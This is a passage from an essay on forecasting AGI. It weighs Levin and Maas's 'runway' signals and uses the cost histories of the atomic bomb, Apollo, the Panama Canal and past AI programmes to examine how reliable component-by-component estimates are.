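The most important condition is a set of **defined sub-problems** that would add up to AGI if people solved them separately. In 2020, Levin and Maas thought that researchers had probably not yet formulated many of the key questions. Since then, Hendrycks and colleagues, AISI and Google DeepMind have published lists of what AI lacks, which is progress. But most items on the lists are closer to "original insight", which nobody knows how to produce on demand, than to "separate uranium-235 from uranium-238", which gives an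 engineer a definite task. Even specialists can be unsure how much they are missing. In its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) says of robots with broad human-level abilities that "we may have some (or most?) of the building blocks".

The comparison doesn't require a perfect list. In 1944, physicists at Los Alamos discovered that a simple gun-type bomb wouldn't work with the plutonium their reactors produced. They had to rely on implosion, a much harder design, and tested it successfully a year later. The project could recover because the physicists knew exactly what the new design had to do. Continual learning, which appears on all three lists, may be the closest AI equivalent. Researchers can describe what they want and have several ideas for achieving it, but no one has shown that any of them works well enough.

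A planner would also need a **known relation between inputs and results**, which Levin and Maas call a production function. Developers have part of one. They can predict fairly well how much better a language model will get at predicting text with more training data and computing power, but they can't say how good at this it must be to count as AGI. The AI Futures Project had the same trouble with time horizons.

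The relation between spending and progress also keeps changing. According to Smith's summary, the Stanford panel found that developers were running short of data and computing power for ever-larger training runs, and that the most advanced work was shifting towards models that reason for longer before they answer. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, argues that the gains from this extra reasoning have been smaller than people believed. A government could therefore buy some improvement with a few hundred billion dollars, but it couldn't calculate how much of the distance to AGI that would cover.

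The evidence for capital intensity is much stronger. Levin and Maas thought a sprint would be more practical if progress depended on things like hardware, because hiring twice as many researchers doesn't reliably produce twice as many discoveries. AI companies now spend very large amounts on hardware. They could be wrong about how far it will get them, but Heitmann and colleagues found that more computing power had driven much of the progress up to 2025.

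AI that does research could strengthen this signal in a way Levin and Maas barely discussed. If a company can run more AI researchers by buying more chips, it can buy research labour quickly. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that this has begun, though the public can't check the report's most important data.

It is less clear how much work AI researchers can usefully do in parallel. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam looked at experiments in which many AI agents work on problems together, and found that adding agents solves more problems in a given time but soon does little to help them solve harder ones. Some models of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, assume that extra agents help far more. Naam says that he had less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change. Many people credit a large group of agents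 with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If they are right, large groups can sometimes do very hard things, at least in mathematics, where other people or programs can check the answer.

Levin and Maas, however, use **parallel approaches** to mean different ways around the same obstacle, not just more workers. The Manhattan Project could have succeeded with uranium even if plutonium had failed. AI developers have many competing projects, but these are based on a smaller number of ideas. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues found that different families of AI systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, which suggests that they could all get stuck at the same point. Yann LeCun and others favour a different approach, in which systems learn a model of the physical world. But far more money goes into language models, so the field is less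 protected against failure than the number of companies suggests.

**Fast feedback** is much easier to get for some kinds of work than for others. A program can check code in seconds, and AI has improved quickly at writing it. Entrepreneur Middle East reports that the best AI systems fixed 4% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, in late 2023 and 96% by 2026. But METR showed some fixes that had passed such tests to the software's maintainers, who would have rejected about half. The tests measured only part of what the maintainers wanted. Many other abilities take longer to test. It may be months before anyone knows whether an AI has run a business well, for instance, and Wiblin notes that AI still struggles to do so.

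Robots are slow to train too, since a physical robot can't practise a task thousands of times faster than real time. In the AAAI survey, 72% of those who answered the questions about AI with a physical body thought that robotics, rather than simulation alone, was useful or essential for the research. Slow training is a serious obstacle if the definition of AGI includes physical skills, but it matters much less if the definition covers only cognitive tasks.

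Levin and Maas's last signal is the **behaviour of key actors**, the companies and governments that may know things the public doesn't. They suggested watching for a government that suddenly becomes more nationalistic about AI research or funds secretive partnerships with companies. The American evidence is mixed. TVW reports that Trump has signed orders limiting state regulation of AI, and according to Smith's summary, governments increasingly treat AI as a question of national security. But Trump has not launched a public crash programme to build AGI. His government seems to want American companies to win, without having concluded that it must take over the work itself.

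A government could also believe that AGI was close and still leave the work to companies. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's main premises, including that enough investment will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but argues that a state takeover doesn't have to follow. Governments didn't need a Manhattan Project for electricity, steel or computing, all of which had important military uses. The lack of a national AGI project is therefore only weak evidence that AI research hasn't yet reached the runway.

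### Whether the basic science is settled

The strongest evidence that many researchers think basic science is still missing comes from the AAAI survey. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not only language models. If these researchers are right, the work needed to reach AGI could not yet be listed when they answered, or at least the list had to include more than scaling up.

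There are several reasons to be cautious about the 76%. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 24 experienced researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and received survey responses from 475 others. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, which don't build the largest models. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would represent about 112 people. The survey also came before most of the evidence about AI speeding up AI research.

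Most of the experts AISI interviewed, by contrast, thought that scaling language models would be enough. Neither group is a random sample of people who understand the problem, but their answers suggest that the disagreement is real and that views vary a good deal depending on whom one asks.

One argument against relying on scaling comes from LeCun. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* sets out his comparison between a language model and a four-year-old child. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which at 3 bytes each comes to 60 terabytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and its eyes have sent its brain around 2 megabytes a second:

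16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

So the child has taken in about twice as much data as the model without reading anything. LeCun concludes that text is too narrow a source for understanding the physical world, and that more text won't be enough.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn. Most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a moment earlier. Children who are blind from birth miss almost all of those 115 terabytes and still develop general intelligence, although they learn from touch, movement and sound. The comparison is also better evidence against training on text alone than against scaling in general, because developers can train larger models on video too. Counting bytes can't settle LeCun's more important claim, that developers need a different kind of system to learn from video.

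In TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who contributed to the AAAI report, criticises companies for investing vast sums in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what they are building. This matters for estimates as well as for safety, because developers who don't know why a method works can't easily tell when it will stop working.

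The best reply to this view is that experts have underestimated scaling before. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) describes a talk by Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the Stanford panel, on why people inside the field had underestimated how far scaling the Transformer would go. Wiblin, who makes podcasts about AI and other global problems, had a similar experience. Early in 2026 he published an account of why people's timelines to AGI were getting longer, and within a year he said it might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. He still gives four reasons why AGI could take a long time. Past underestimates should make people less confident that scaling is about to fail, but they don't show that it will reach AGI.

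Part of the disagreement may come from the word "scaling". Every large developer has done more than make its models bigger. OpenAI, for example, trained models to reason at length, and people can reasonably disagree about whether this was a new idea or more scaling. Someone could therefore agree with the 76% and still expect AGI within five years, if they think companies will find the missing ideas as they go. Levin and Maas care about how hard those ideas will be to find. They would count AI as on the runway if "a large number of well-paid computer scientists" could confidently expect to solve the remaining problems. Khoja and Hiscott think this is true of every problem except continual learning, but LeCun clearly doesn't.

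### What the budgets imply

In 2020, Levin and Maas considered funding as well as the science. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. Training GPT-3 had cost about $12 million. Levin and Maas reasoned that Silicon Valley would be investing far more if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was within reach, and they took the low investment as significant evidence that the field had not yet reached the runway.

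AI companies have since raised such budgets, taking in $226 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Entrepreneur Middle East. If the lack of such budgets was evidence against the runway, their appearance must be evidence for it, though it may not be as strong.

Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief that AI is on the runway. They think developers would get huge budgets with a probability of 90% if it is, and 10% if it isn't. When the budgets fail to appear, their belief should fall to

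(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 5%

When the budgets do appear, it should rise to

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

Now suppose developers could easily raise the money for other reasons, so the 10% should be 60%. Without the budgets, the belief would still fall from 30% to about 10%, but with them it would rise only to 39%. The starting numbers are invented, but they show that Levin and Maas could have been right to draw a fairly strong conclusion from small budgets in 2020, even though large budgets in 2026 are much weaker evidence.

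There are good reasons to think 60% is closer to the truth than 10%. Companies can earn a great deal from AI that falls well short of AGI. Entrepreneur Middle East reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion in 2024 to $65 billion by August 2026, and investors might pay for more data centres just to serve those customers. Investors might also be caught up in a bubble, which the Stanford panel reports many people fear. Each company may also spend heavily because its rivals do. A better signal would be how much computing power developers devote to research rather than to running products for customers, and what they learn from that research.

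Levin and Maas warned that any company, investor or government could misjudge where the runway begins. They thought DARPA had done so in the 1980s, when it spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative. They added that even if nine out of ten sprints started too early, the tenth would make the possibility worth taking seriously. That is a good reason for governments to prepare, though it doesn't suggest that the current spending is well timed.

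They were wrong about who could pay. They described a Manhattan-scale AGI project as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which no private company and only a few rich states could afford. OpenAI's $122 billion funding round alone was larger than the $80 billion a year they had in mind, although the company may spend the money over several years and partly on its products. If that round counts as an existing project, 10 to 100 times as much would be $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion, or about 4% to 40% of US GDP. Even the United States would struggle to pay the lower figure every year. A government that starts now can combine companies' chips and researchers, as Berg and Ho proposed, but it can no longer multiply the field's budget the way Roosevelt did for uranium research.

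If the US government launches such a project, its experts may still not have seen a clear route to AGI. Levin and Maas themselves expected governments to start early, even while unsure that the science was ready, because they would reason that if they could sprint to AGI, so could the other side.

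## How estimates for large projects have compared with results

A government that launches an AGI project will want estimates of the cost and completion date before anyone knows how the work will go. The planners of the atomic bomb and the Moon landings had to provide both. They listed what they had to build and estimated the cost of each item, so we can use their papers to test the component-by-component method on projects that we now know were feasible.

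### The bomb cost nearly five times the estimate

Early cost estimates for the atomic bomb varied with how much of the work they covered. In November 1941, a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million (*The Manhattan Project*). The following May, the chemist James Conant, who helped direct the research, thought that taking five production methods to full scale would cost $500 million (Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*). Yet General Leslie Groves wrote in a memoir that when he took over that September, nobody expected the whole project to cost even $100 million (quoted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending*, 2025).

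The best-documented estimate came in December 1942, two weeks after the first controlled chain reaction. Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime research, sent the government a *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, which estimated the cost of each production method. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists what had been spent on each by the end of 1945.

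| Item | Bush's estimate | Spent by end of 1945 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant (uranium) | $150 million | $512 million | 3.4 |
| Reactors (plutonium) | $100 million | $390 million | 3.9 |
| Electromagnetic plant (uranium) | $10 million | $478 million | 48 |
| Heavy water plants | $20 million | $27 million | 1.3 |
| Everything else | $120 million | $483 million | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **$400 million** | **$1,890 million** | **4.7** |

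The ratios for single plants are rough because Bush's estimates covered construction, while the later figures include running costs. The totals are more comparable because his $400 million estimate included them too. The Department of Energy says in *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* that Bush itemised $500 million, but in his report he asked for $315 million on top of the $85 million already available.

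Bush wrote that nobody could estimate the amount "even approximately because of the many completely unknown factors". The figure had already grown since June for two reasons. Physicists had raised their estimate of the material needed for each bomb from 5–10 kilograms to as much as 25, which meant bigger plants. The planners had also hoped to narrow four production methods to one or two within six months, but they felt safe dropping only one.

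About three-quarters of the overrun came from the four items Bush had priced separately, and the electromagnetic plant accounted for the largest part. His $10 million would have bought a pilot plant with 110 separating cells. The engineers who reviewed the project said that making a kilogram of uranium a day this way would take at least 22,000 cells, 200 times as many, so they didn't consider it practical unless each cell could do about five times as much. At the pilot plant's price, 22,000 cells would cost $2 billion, and a fivefold improvement would bring that down to $400 million. The Army built a full-scale plant anyway, and it produced the final enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The report therefore already contained the figures needed for a good estimate, but Bush's total was too low because he assumed that the project wouldn't need a full-size electromagnetic plant.

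The estimated dates were much more accurate. Bush saw a good chance that bomb production would begin by the end of June 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July. He had told Roosevelt to expect enough material for six bombs by the middle of the year, and by August the project had made four. The managers kept close to this schedule by spending more. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), they built full-scale plants without building pilot plants first, and then had to deal with shutdowns and constant repairs. This matters for analogies to the bomb project because its duration depended on its cost. If the government had held the project to $400 million, the bomb would have taken longer.

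### Webb's discount

NASA's first serious estimate for a Moon landing came from a group led by the engineer George Low. Seamans (2005), who was NASA's general manager at the time, describes its work in *Project Apollo*. On 6 January 1961, NASA's leaders asked the group how much a landing would cost and how long it would take. Three days later they clarified that specific dates and costs were "not possible at this time". In February the group nevertheless estimated $3 billion for spacecraft and $4 billion for rockets, with a landing in 1968 or 1969 if the craft could meet and dock in orbit, and a year or two later if NASA had to build a larger rocket. It believed the project would require no fundamental inventions.

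Astronauts landed in July 1969, within the group's range, but the group's cost estimate was far too low. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, used NASA's budget submissions to calculate that Apollo cost $25.8 billion, close to the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973. Adding the Gemini flights, on which astronauts practised docking, and the robotic probes that scouted the Moon brings the total to $28 billion, four times the group's estimate. Dreier also explains that a lower figure still in circulation, $19.4 billion, leaves out ground facilities and salaries and undercounts the direct costs by nearly $1 billion.

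Dreier's breakdown shows where the other $21 billion came from. Half came from spacecraft and rockets, which the group had listed. Spacecraft cost $8.1 billion and rockets $9.4 billion, together $10.5 billion more than the estimate. The other half went to operations, facilities, salaries, Gemini and the probes, much of which Seamans says the group had left out or priced far too low. The estimate fell this far short even though the project's engineers already knew in principle how to do everything, so the project had reached what Levin and Maas would call the runway.

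James Webb, who became NASA's head that February, didn't trust the estimates. According to a NASA symposium paper quoted in The Strategist, managers had already padded the engineers' $7 billion estimate to $10–12 billion. Within hours of receiving that figure, Webb applied an "administrator's discount" to NASA's ability to predict costs and gave Vice President Lyndon Johnson a figure of $20 billion. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* instead reports estimates of $10 billion and then $13 billion before Webb raised them. The details are uncertain, but *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, which reproduces a NASA history, also gives about $20 billion as the agency's initial estimate.

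Webb's figure was too low by 21%, and the engineers' by 72%. Webb had seen many agencies' estimates when he ran the federal budget office in the 1940s, and he didn't need to know which parts of Apollo would cost more. By spring 1962, according to NASA, the manufacturer of Apollo's command and service modules had substantially raised its price. The estimate for the launch complex in Florida rose from about $400 million to $482 million in roughly a year, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*.

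Apollo also shows why claims about overruns need a stated baseline. It cost 3.6 times the engineers' estimate but only 1.3 times the estimate Webb gave the White House. Someone can therefore make large projects look hopeless or predictable by choosing which estimate to use.

### Two attempts at Panama

The Manhattan Project and Apollo went over budget, but their plans, unlike the first plan for the Panama Canal, included most of what the projects needed.

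In 1879 Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had led the building of the Suez Canal, presided over a congress in Paris that chose a sea-level canal across Panama, with no locks. The delegates expected it to take twelve years and cost about 1.07 billion francs. A technical commission then reduced the estimate to eight years and 843 million francs, and de Lesseps lowered the cost estimate to 658 million before he sold shares to the public. His company started work in 1881 and collapsed in 1889, and some 800,000 French investors lost money. It had spent about 1.4 billion francs, more than twice his estimate, and most of the digging remained.

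De Lesseps had relied on a poor analogy with an earlier megaproject, the Suez Canal, which runs at sea level through flat, dry ground. The route in Panama crossed a ridge about 100 metres high, where heavy rain kept sending wet clay sliding back into the cut. It also followed the Chagres, a river that could rise by several metres in a day, so a sea-level canal would have needed some way to keep the floods out.

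Perhaps 20,000 workers died during the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, most of them from yellow fever and malaria. The company knew that Panama was unhealthy and built good hospitals, but its doctors blamed bad air and filth. Nurses stood the bed legs in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes bred in the bowls. Carlos Finlay, a Cuban doctor, suggested in 1881 that mosquitoes spread yellow fever, but he convinced few colleagues. Scientists didn't show that mosquitoes carry malaria until 1897, and US Army doctors confirmed Finlay's theory in 1900.

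After the Americans took over in 1904, yellow fever broke out again and many of their staff fled. William Gorgas, the Army doctor in charge of sanitation, then sent teams to fumigate houses, screen windows, and drain standing water or cover it with oil. Within about two years they had eliminated yellow fever from the area and greatly reduced malaria. About 5,600 workers died from accidents and disease during the ten years of American construction.

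The Americans also nearly repeated the other French mistake, planning a canal at sea level. In 1905, a board of engineers voted eight to five for that design. John Stevens, the chief engineer, had seen the Chagres River flood, and he helped persuade President Theodore Roosevelt and Congress to choose locks instead. The builders dammed the river to make a lake 26 metres above the sea, and the locks lift ships to the lake and lower them on the other side. This design required far less digging, and it turned the river from a danger into the canal's water supply.

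In 1906, supporters of a lock design for the Panama Canal estimated that construction would cost about $140 million. Two years later, after the Americans had decided on larger locks and a wider channel, the estimate was $298 million. Sanitation, administration, and payments to Panama and the French company brought the total to $375 million. The canal opened in August 1914, and accounts of its final cost range from $352 million to the usually quoted $375 million. Construction cost about twice the 1906 estimate, but the builders met the 1908 estimate, which was made after four years of work had shown them what the job involved.

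The French plan lacked two decisive items, locks and mosquito control. A French engineer, Adolphe Godin de Lépinay, had proposed a dam, a lake and locks to the congress in 1879, but the delegates outvoted him. The plan left out mosquito control because almost nobody knew it was needed. More careful discussion might have led the planners to include locks, but only medical research could have shown them the need for mosquito control. More money wouldn't have solved that problem either, because it would have paid for more workers, many of whom would have died.

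Sanitation and locks were decisive for the Panama Canal, but neither had to be expensive. The 1908 estimate allowed about $20 million for sanitation, 5% of the total, and building locks cost less than digging down to sea level. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bombs, took 4% of that project's spending. A list of gaps in AI could therefore cover 95% of the eventual cost and still leave out what determines whether the project succeeds.

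### Counting the attempts that failed

When people compare AGI with the Panama Canal, they usually mean the American project rather than the earlier French attempt, which failed. Famous megaprojects are famous largely because they succeeded, so they are a biased sample of what happens when a country attempts something very difficult.

The usual examples make success look certain because they leave out failed attempts at the same goals. The French failed at Panama before the Americans succeeded. Germany had scientists working on nuclear weapons during the Second World War but never came close to a bomb. Seamans describes the Soviet Union's attempt to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, which depended on a giant rocket, the N-1, that exploded in testing. Including these failures changes the record from three successes out of three to three out of six. This isn't a real success rate, because the German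 effort was much smaller than the American one and a different choice of attempts would give a different number.

Using an unfinished project as a precedent for AGI means basing one forecast on another. In 2020, Levin and Maas cited ITER, an international fusion reactor in France, as costing just under $2 billion a year over 12 years of construction, but these figures were projections. In 2024, ITER's managers postponed the start of research operations to 2034.

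### AI programmes that missed their aims

Earlier large AI programmes are a closer comparison for AGI than canals are. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It planned to spend about $600 million in the first five years and to demonstrate the results in three military projects: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

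The programme spent about $1 billion over ten years. In a 1985 demonstration, the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace, and DARPA ended work on it a few years later. The programme improved parallel computers and speech recognition but did not produce anything like general machine intelligence. Levin and Maas think DARPA was pursuing that goal with a very primitive idea of what it would take.

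DARPA was partly responding to Japan. In 1982, the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers, which would draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge and, its planners hoped, eventually converse with people and translate between languages. Early plans reportedly called for about ¥100 billion of public money, and the government spent a little over ¥50 billion, or around $400 million. The researchers built working machines that performed logical steps very fast, but the machines couldn't do the more human-like tasks that had attracted the world's attention. Ordinary computers had also become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted special ones.

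The Japanese project did better than Apollo on budget and schedule because a government can decide in advance to spend a fixed sum on research for ten years and then stop. Such a programme can't go far over budget, so if its plans are wrong, it achieves less than expected. An AGI project with a fixed budget might fail in the same way, and historians who looked only at cost overruns would count it as a success.

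Cyc is the best test of a component-by-component estimate in AI, because its founder estimated the labour it would take. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to give computers common sense. His team would write down everyday facts that people rarely state, such as that a person who dies stays dead, in a logical language that a program could reason with. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

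By 2017, Cyc contained more than 24 million rules and facts and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. That was at least three times the labour Lenat had originally estimated, and about a hundred times as many entries. His estimate works out at about 700 rules per person-year, and his staff and their software seem to have managed many times that. He had underestimated how fast the work would go and, by a wider margin, how much of it there would be. Turing's estimate of sixty programmers also depended on a guess about the size of the job.

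Cyc still lacked an adult's common sense after 24 million entries. Companies found uses for it, but large language models, which learned from text that nobody had translated into logic, later answered a much wider range of everyday questions. The total effort Lenat's approach would have required is unknown, because developers found another way to close much of the gap in common sense before anyone finished the list of entries.

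### What happens to projects in general

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies megaprojects, has collected a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. In *How Big Things Get Done*, he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that 47.9% of them finished on or under budget. Only 8.5% met both their budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

The size of cost overruns depends heavily on the kind of project. In Flyvbjerg's data, the average overrun is 1% for solar power, 16% for roads, 73% for information technology (IT) and 120% for nuclear power stations. Solar farms consist of many identical panels, so builders get better with practice and a mistake affects only a small part of the whole. A nuclear power station is closer to a single large, custom-made object. IT projects are also especially prone to extreme overruns. About 18% go more than 50%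 over budget, and the average overrun in that group is 447%.

An AGI project would include some work that is repetitive and some that is not. Developers have built many data centres, which hold thousands of similar racks of chips, so estimates for a data centre may be fairly reliable. Research into continual learning is far less repetitive.

Some construction researchers, notably Peter Love, question whether Flyvbjerg's projects are representative and whether he measures overruns from the right estimates. The second question is hard to settle, as Apollo's two ratios show. But the critics mostly argue that overruns are smaller than he reports or have different causes, and better data is unlikely to show that large, unfamiliar projects usually cost what their planners first estimated.

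A 1981 study of such projects by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, may be more relevant to AGI than averages for roads. Edward Merrow and his colleagues examined 44 chemical and fuel plants, many of them the first of their kind. Estimates made while a process was still in research averaged only about half the final cost. Estimates improved as engineers defined the project in more detail. The planners' lack of information and their use of unproven technology explained much more of the error than unexpected inflation, new regulations and bad weather did.

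Merrow and his colleagues found that for every ten percentage points of a plant's cost spent on technology without previous commercial use, the ratio of estimated to final cost fell by about three percentage points. They also found that each additional process step that nobody had used commercially reduced output late in the first year by about ten percentage points of design capacity. A plant with three such steps could cost twice its estimate and run well below full capacity.

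### Turning a record of overruns into a forecast

Reference class forecasting uses this kind of record to correct new estimates. The forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and ranks the overruns. The forecaster then decides how much risk of going over budget is acceptable and increases the new estimate to match. If a 20% risk is acceptable, for example, the increase, or uplift, is the one that would have been enough for 80% of the past projects.

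Edinburgh's planners used the method for a tram line in 2004. Their base estimate was £255 million, and they had added 25% for surprises, making about £320 million. Among past rail projects, half had gone over by 40% or less, and 80% had gone over by 57% or less. The uplifted estimates were therefore

255 × 1.40 = £357 million, for a 50% chance of staying within budget

255 × 1.57 ≈ £400 million, for an 80% chance

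The planners' allowance for surprises was smaller than past surprises had been, although no one could point to a mistake in their list.

The tramway that opened in 2014 followed much the same route towards the airport and cost £776 million, much more than either figure. That cost included some work for a longer network that the city had put on hold. The forecast allowed a 20% chance of going over £400 million, so one bad result doesn't refute it. But an 80% limit doesn't show how far costs could exceed it in the other 20% of cases.

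Nobody can do the same calculation for AGI, because it requires finished AGI projects with original estimates, and there are none. Forecasters could widen the class to first-of-a-kind technological goals, but they would then have to decide whether to include the French canal, Cyc and the Fifth Generation project, which never reached their goals and so have no final cost. The uplift is too low if these failures are excluded, but including them requires a probability of failure as well as an overrun, and that probability depends on which failures people remember.

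The American canal's construction cost 2.1 times its 1906 estimate, Apollo cost 3.6 times its engineers' estimate, and the bomb cost 4.7 times Bush's. Someone with a complete, priced list of the work needed for AGI might reasonably expect to pay two to five times the total. That range would still be a guess based on three projects that succeeded, so it wouldn't account for the possibility of never finishing. The published lists of gaps also don't include a total to multiply.

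Some parts of an AGI project have a usable reference class. A government could collect the estimated and final costs of recent data centres and power stations, and apply an uplift to its estimates for those items only. This would help it predict what the buildings would cost, but not whether they would produce AGI.

### Why longer lists help and still fall short

People also underestimate how long ordinary tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks have taken longer. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Even when they imagined that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49.

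Listing the parts of a task seems to make time estimates more accurate. Kruger and Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, asked people how long they would need for jobs such as holiday shopping, formatting a document or preparing food. People who first listed the steps gave longer estimates. Where the researchers timed the work, these estimates were also closer to the actual times. Listing made more difference for complicated tasks, which have more steps to forget.

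*Allocating Time to Future Tasks* (Forsyth and Burt, 2008) reports three experiments in which people set aside more total time when they scheduled each part of a job separately than when they scheduled the job as a whole. Rounding might have explained this, because rounding each of ten short jobs up to the next five minutes could add a lot of time. In the third experiment, people therefore marked times on a line instead of giving numbers, and the effect remained.

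These experiments are consistent with the history of large projects, in which planners who itemise everything often still finish late and over budget. The experiments found that itemising makes estimates longer than a guess about the whole, but both can be too low. The family renovating their house might have guessed $50,000 before they walked through it with a notebook. Their list came to $64,000, which was closer to their neighbours' median bill of $85,000 but still below it.

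Planners also face pressures that people in experiments don't. A low estimate helped de Lesseps sell shares, while a student gains nothing by underestimating how long it will take to format a document. Flyvbjerg thinks such pressure explains many overruns on public projects, because the proposals that look cheapest are most likely to win approval. AI companies raising money have a similar reason to make the remaining work look short, although some could gain more by making it look expensive.

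The largest difference is in what the planners know. People who shop or cook have done it before, so listing the steps reminds them of things they already know. Listing helped least with Bush's electromagnetic plant and Lenat's rules. The plant was on the list, but at one forty-eighth of its eventual cost. Nobody could have remembered the number of rules, because nobody had ever written them all down.

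Some forecasters add an allowance for difficulties they have not identified. In the AI 2027 forecast, Lifland's allowance added about 15% to his medians for the named gaps. Edinburgh allowed 25% for a tram line, a kind of project engineers had completed many times, so 15% looks small for a project nobody has finished. However, Lifland's wide ranges for the named gaps leave room for much longer delays, which makes his forecast less confident than this comparison suggests.

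A careful planner in 1879 who divided the Panama Canal project into hundreds of smaller jobs would have produced a longer and better estimate than de Lesseps did. The plan would have included more hospital beds, and probably more of the bowls of water that were put under the bed legs to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in those bowls, and because doctors had not yet established that mosquitoes spread yellow fever and malaria, the more detailed plan would probably still have missed this risk.

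## Can the missing capabilities be listed and combined?

A list of the capabilities AI lacks may be incomplete, as the early plans for the Panama Canal were. Even with a complete list, a forecaster must decide how to combine the items to get a date. They might add up the times, take the longest one, or multiply probabilities, and these rules can give very different answers from the same estimates.

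### New gaps behind the old ones

Critics of the AI 2027 forecast argued that lists of gaps have a poor record in AI. People misjudge which abilities a task needs, so they find new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. The usual example is chess, which once seemed to require general intelligence, but the programs that beat world champions could do nothing else. One of the forecasters agreed that chess was a warning, but thought it had usually been clear that AI could pass the earlier tests and still be nowhere near doing an engineer's job.

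The critics also pointed out that the seven gaps left out the ability to come up with new ideas. The forecaster replied that a superhuman coder may not need this ability much. That is fair, because the definition covers writing code and not choosing what to research, but leaving the ability out of a list for AGI would be a serious omission.

In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, on his blog Second Thoughts, the programmer Steve Newman suspects that people can't see what an impressive AI model lacks until a better one comes along. He compares this to an annual computer graphics conference he attended in the 1980s and 1990s, which showed the year's best films. One year he would marvel at how real an adventurer looked in flickering torchlight. The next year he would see an algorithm that made hair move properly, and the adventurer's hair would suddenly look like a cartoon's. In August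 2025 he was sure that current AI wasn't AGI, but admitted that he didn't know why. The possible answers included memory, continual learning, judgement and insight, but he thought each was debatable.

GPT-5 had just exposed a gap of this kind. Until then, ChatGPT users decided for themselves whether a question needed a slower reasoning model. GPT-5 makes that choice automatically, and many users reported that it often chose wrongly. While users made the choice themselves, there was little reason to list "knowing when to think" as a missing capability.

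How much this matters depends on how fast new gaps appear. Suppose a list has n gaps, and closing each one reveals r new ones on average, all equally hard. If r is less than 1, the total is

n × (1 + r + r² + …) = n ÷ (1 − r)

If closing each gap reveals an average of r new ones, a list of five gaps grows to ten when r is 0.5 and to 25 when r is 0.8. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Lifland's allowance of about 15% for unknown difficulties implies one new gap for every seven or eight that AI closes. People who find the history of AI discouraging would choose a much higher r.

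But new gaps can also be smaller than the old ones. Graphics artists can still list flaws in how computers render hair, skin and water, yet films are full of computer-generated scenery that most viewers never notice. A technology can reach a fixed standard even if the list of its imperfections never ends, which is another reason to state the standard before making the list.

### Allowing for gaps that nobody has listed

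The simplest reply to the objection is to add an allowance for unknown gaps, as Lifland did. Forecasters could estimate its size by comparing two lists of gaps and counting how many appear on both. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one team lists eight gaps and another, working separately, lists ten, of which five are also on the first list. The first team therefore found half of the gaps that the second team found. If it found half of all gaps, there are

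8 × 10 ÷ 5 = 16

The two teams have named 13 different gaps between them, so about three are still missing.

This would probably give too low a number for AI. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, but AI researchers read the same papers and test the same models, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would. It also can't count gaps that nobody can think of. For example, engineers comparing their lists for the Panama Canal in 1879 would not have learned that mosquitoes spread disease, no matter how many of them took part.

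Counting gaps is also difficult because one label may cover many abilities. Newman suspects that terms like "judgement", "insight" and "sample-efficient learning", which means learning from few examples, are crude in this way. A teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours and were still progressing towards driving on motorways and in snow. People also need few examples to spot the rule in a visual puzzle or to settle into a new job. These could all be one skill or several, and if they are several, a list that gives them a single entry is too short.

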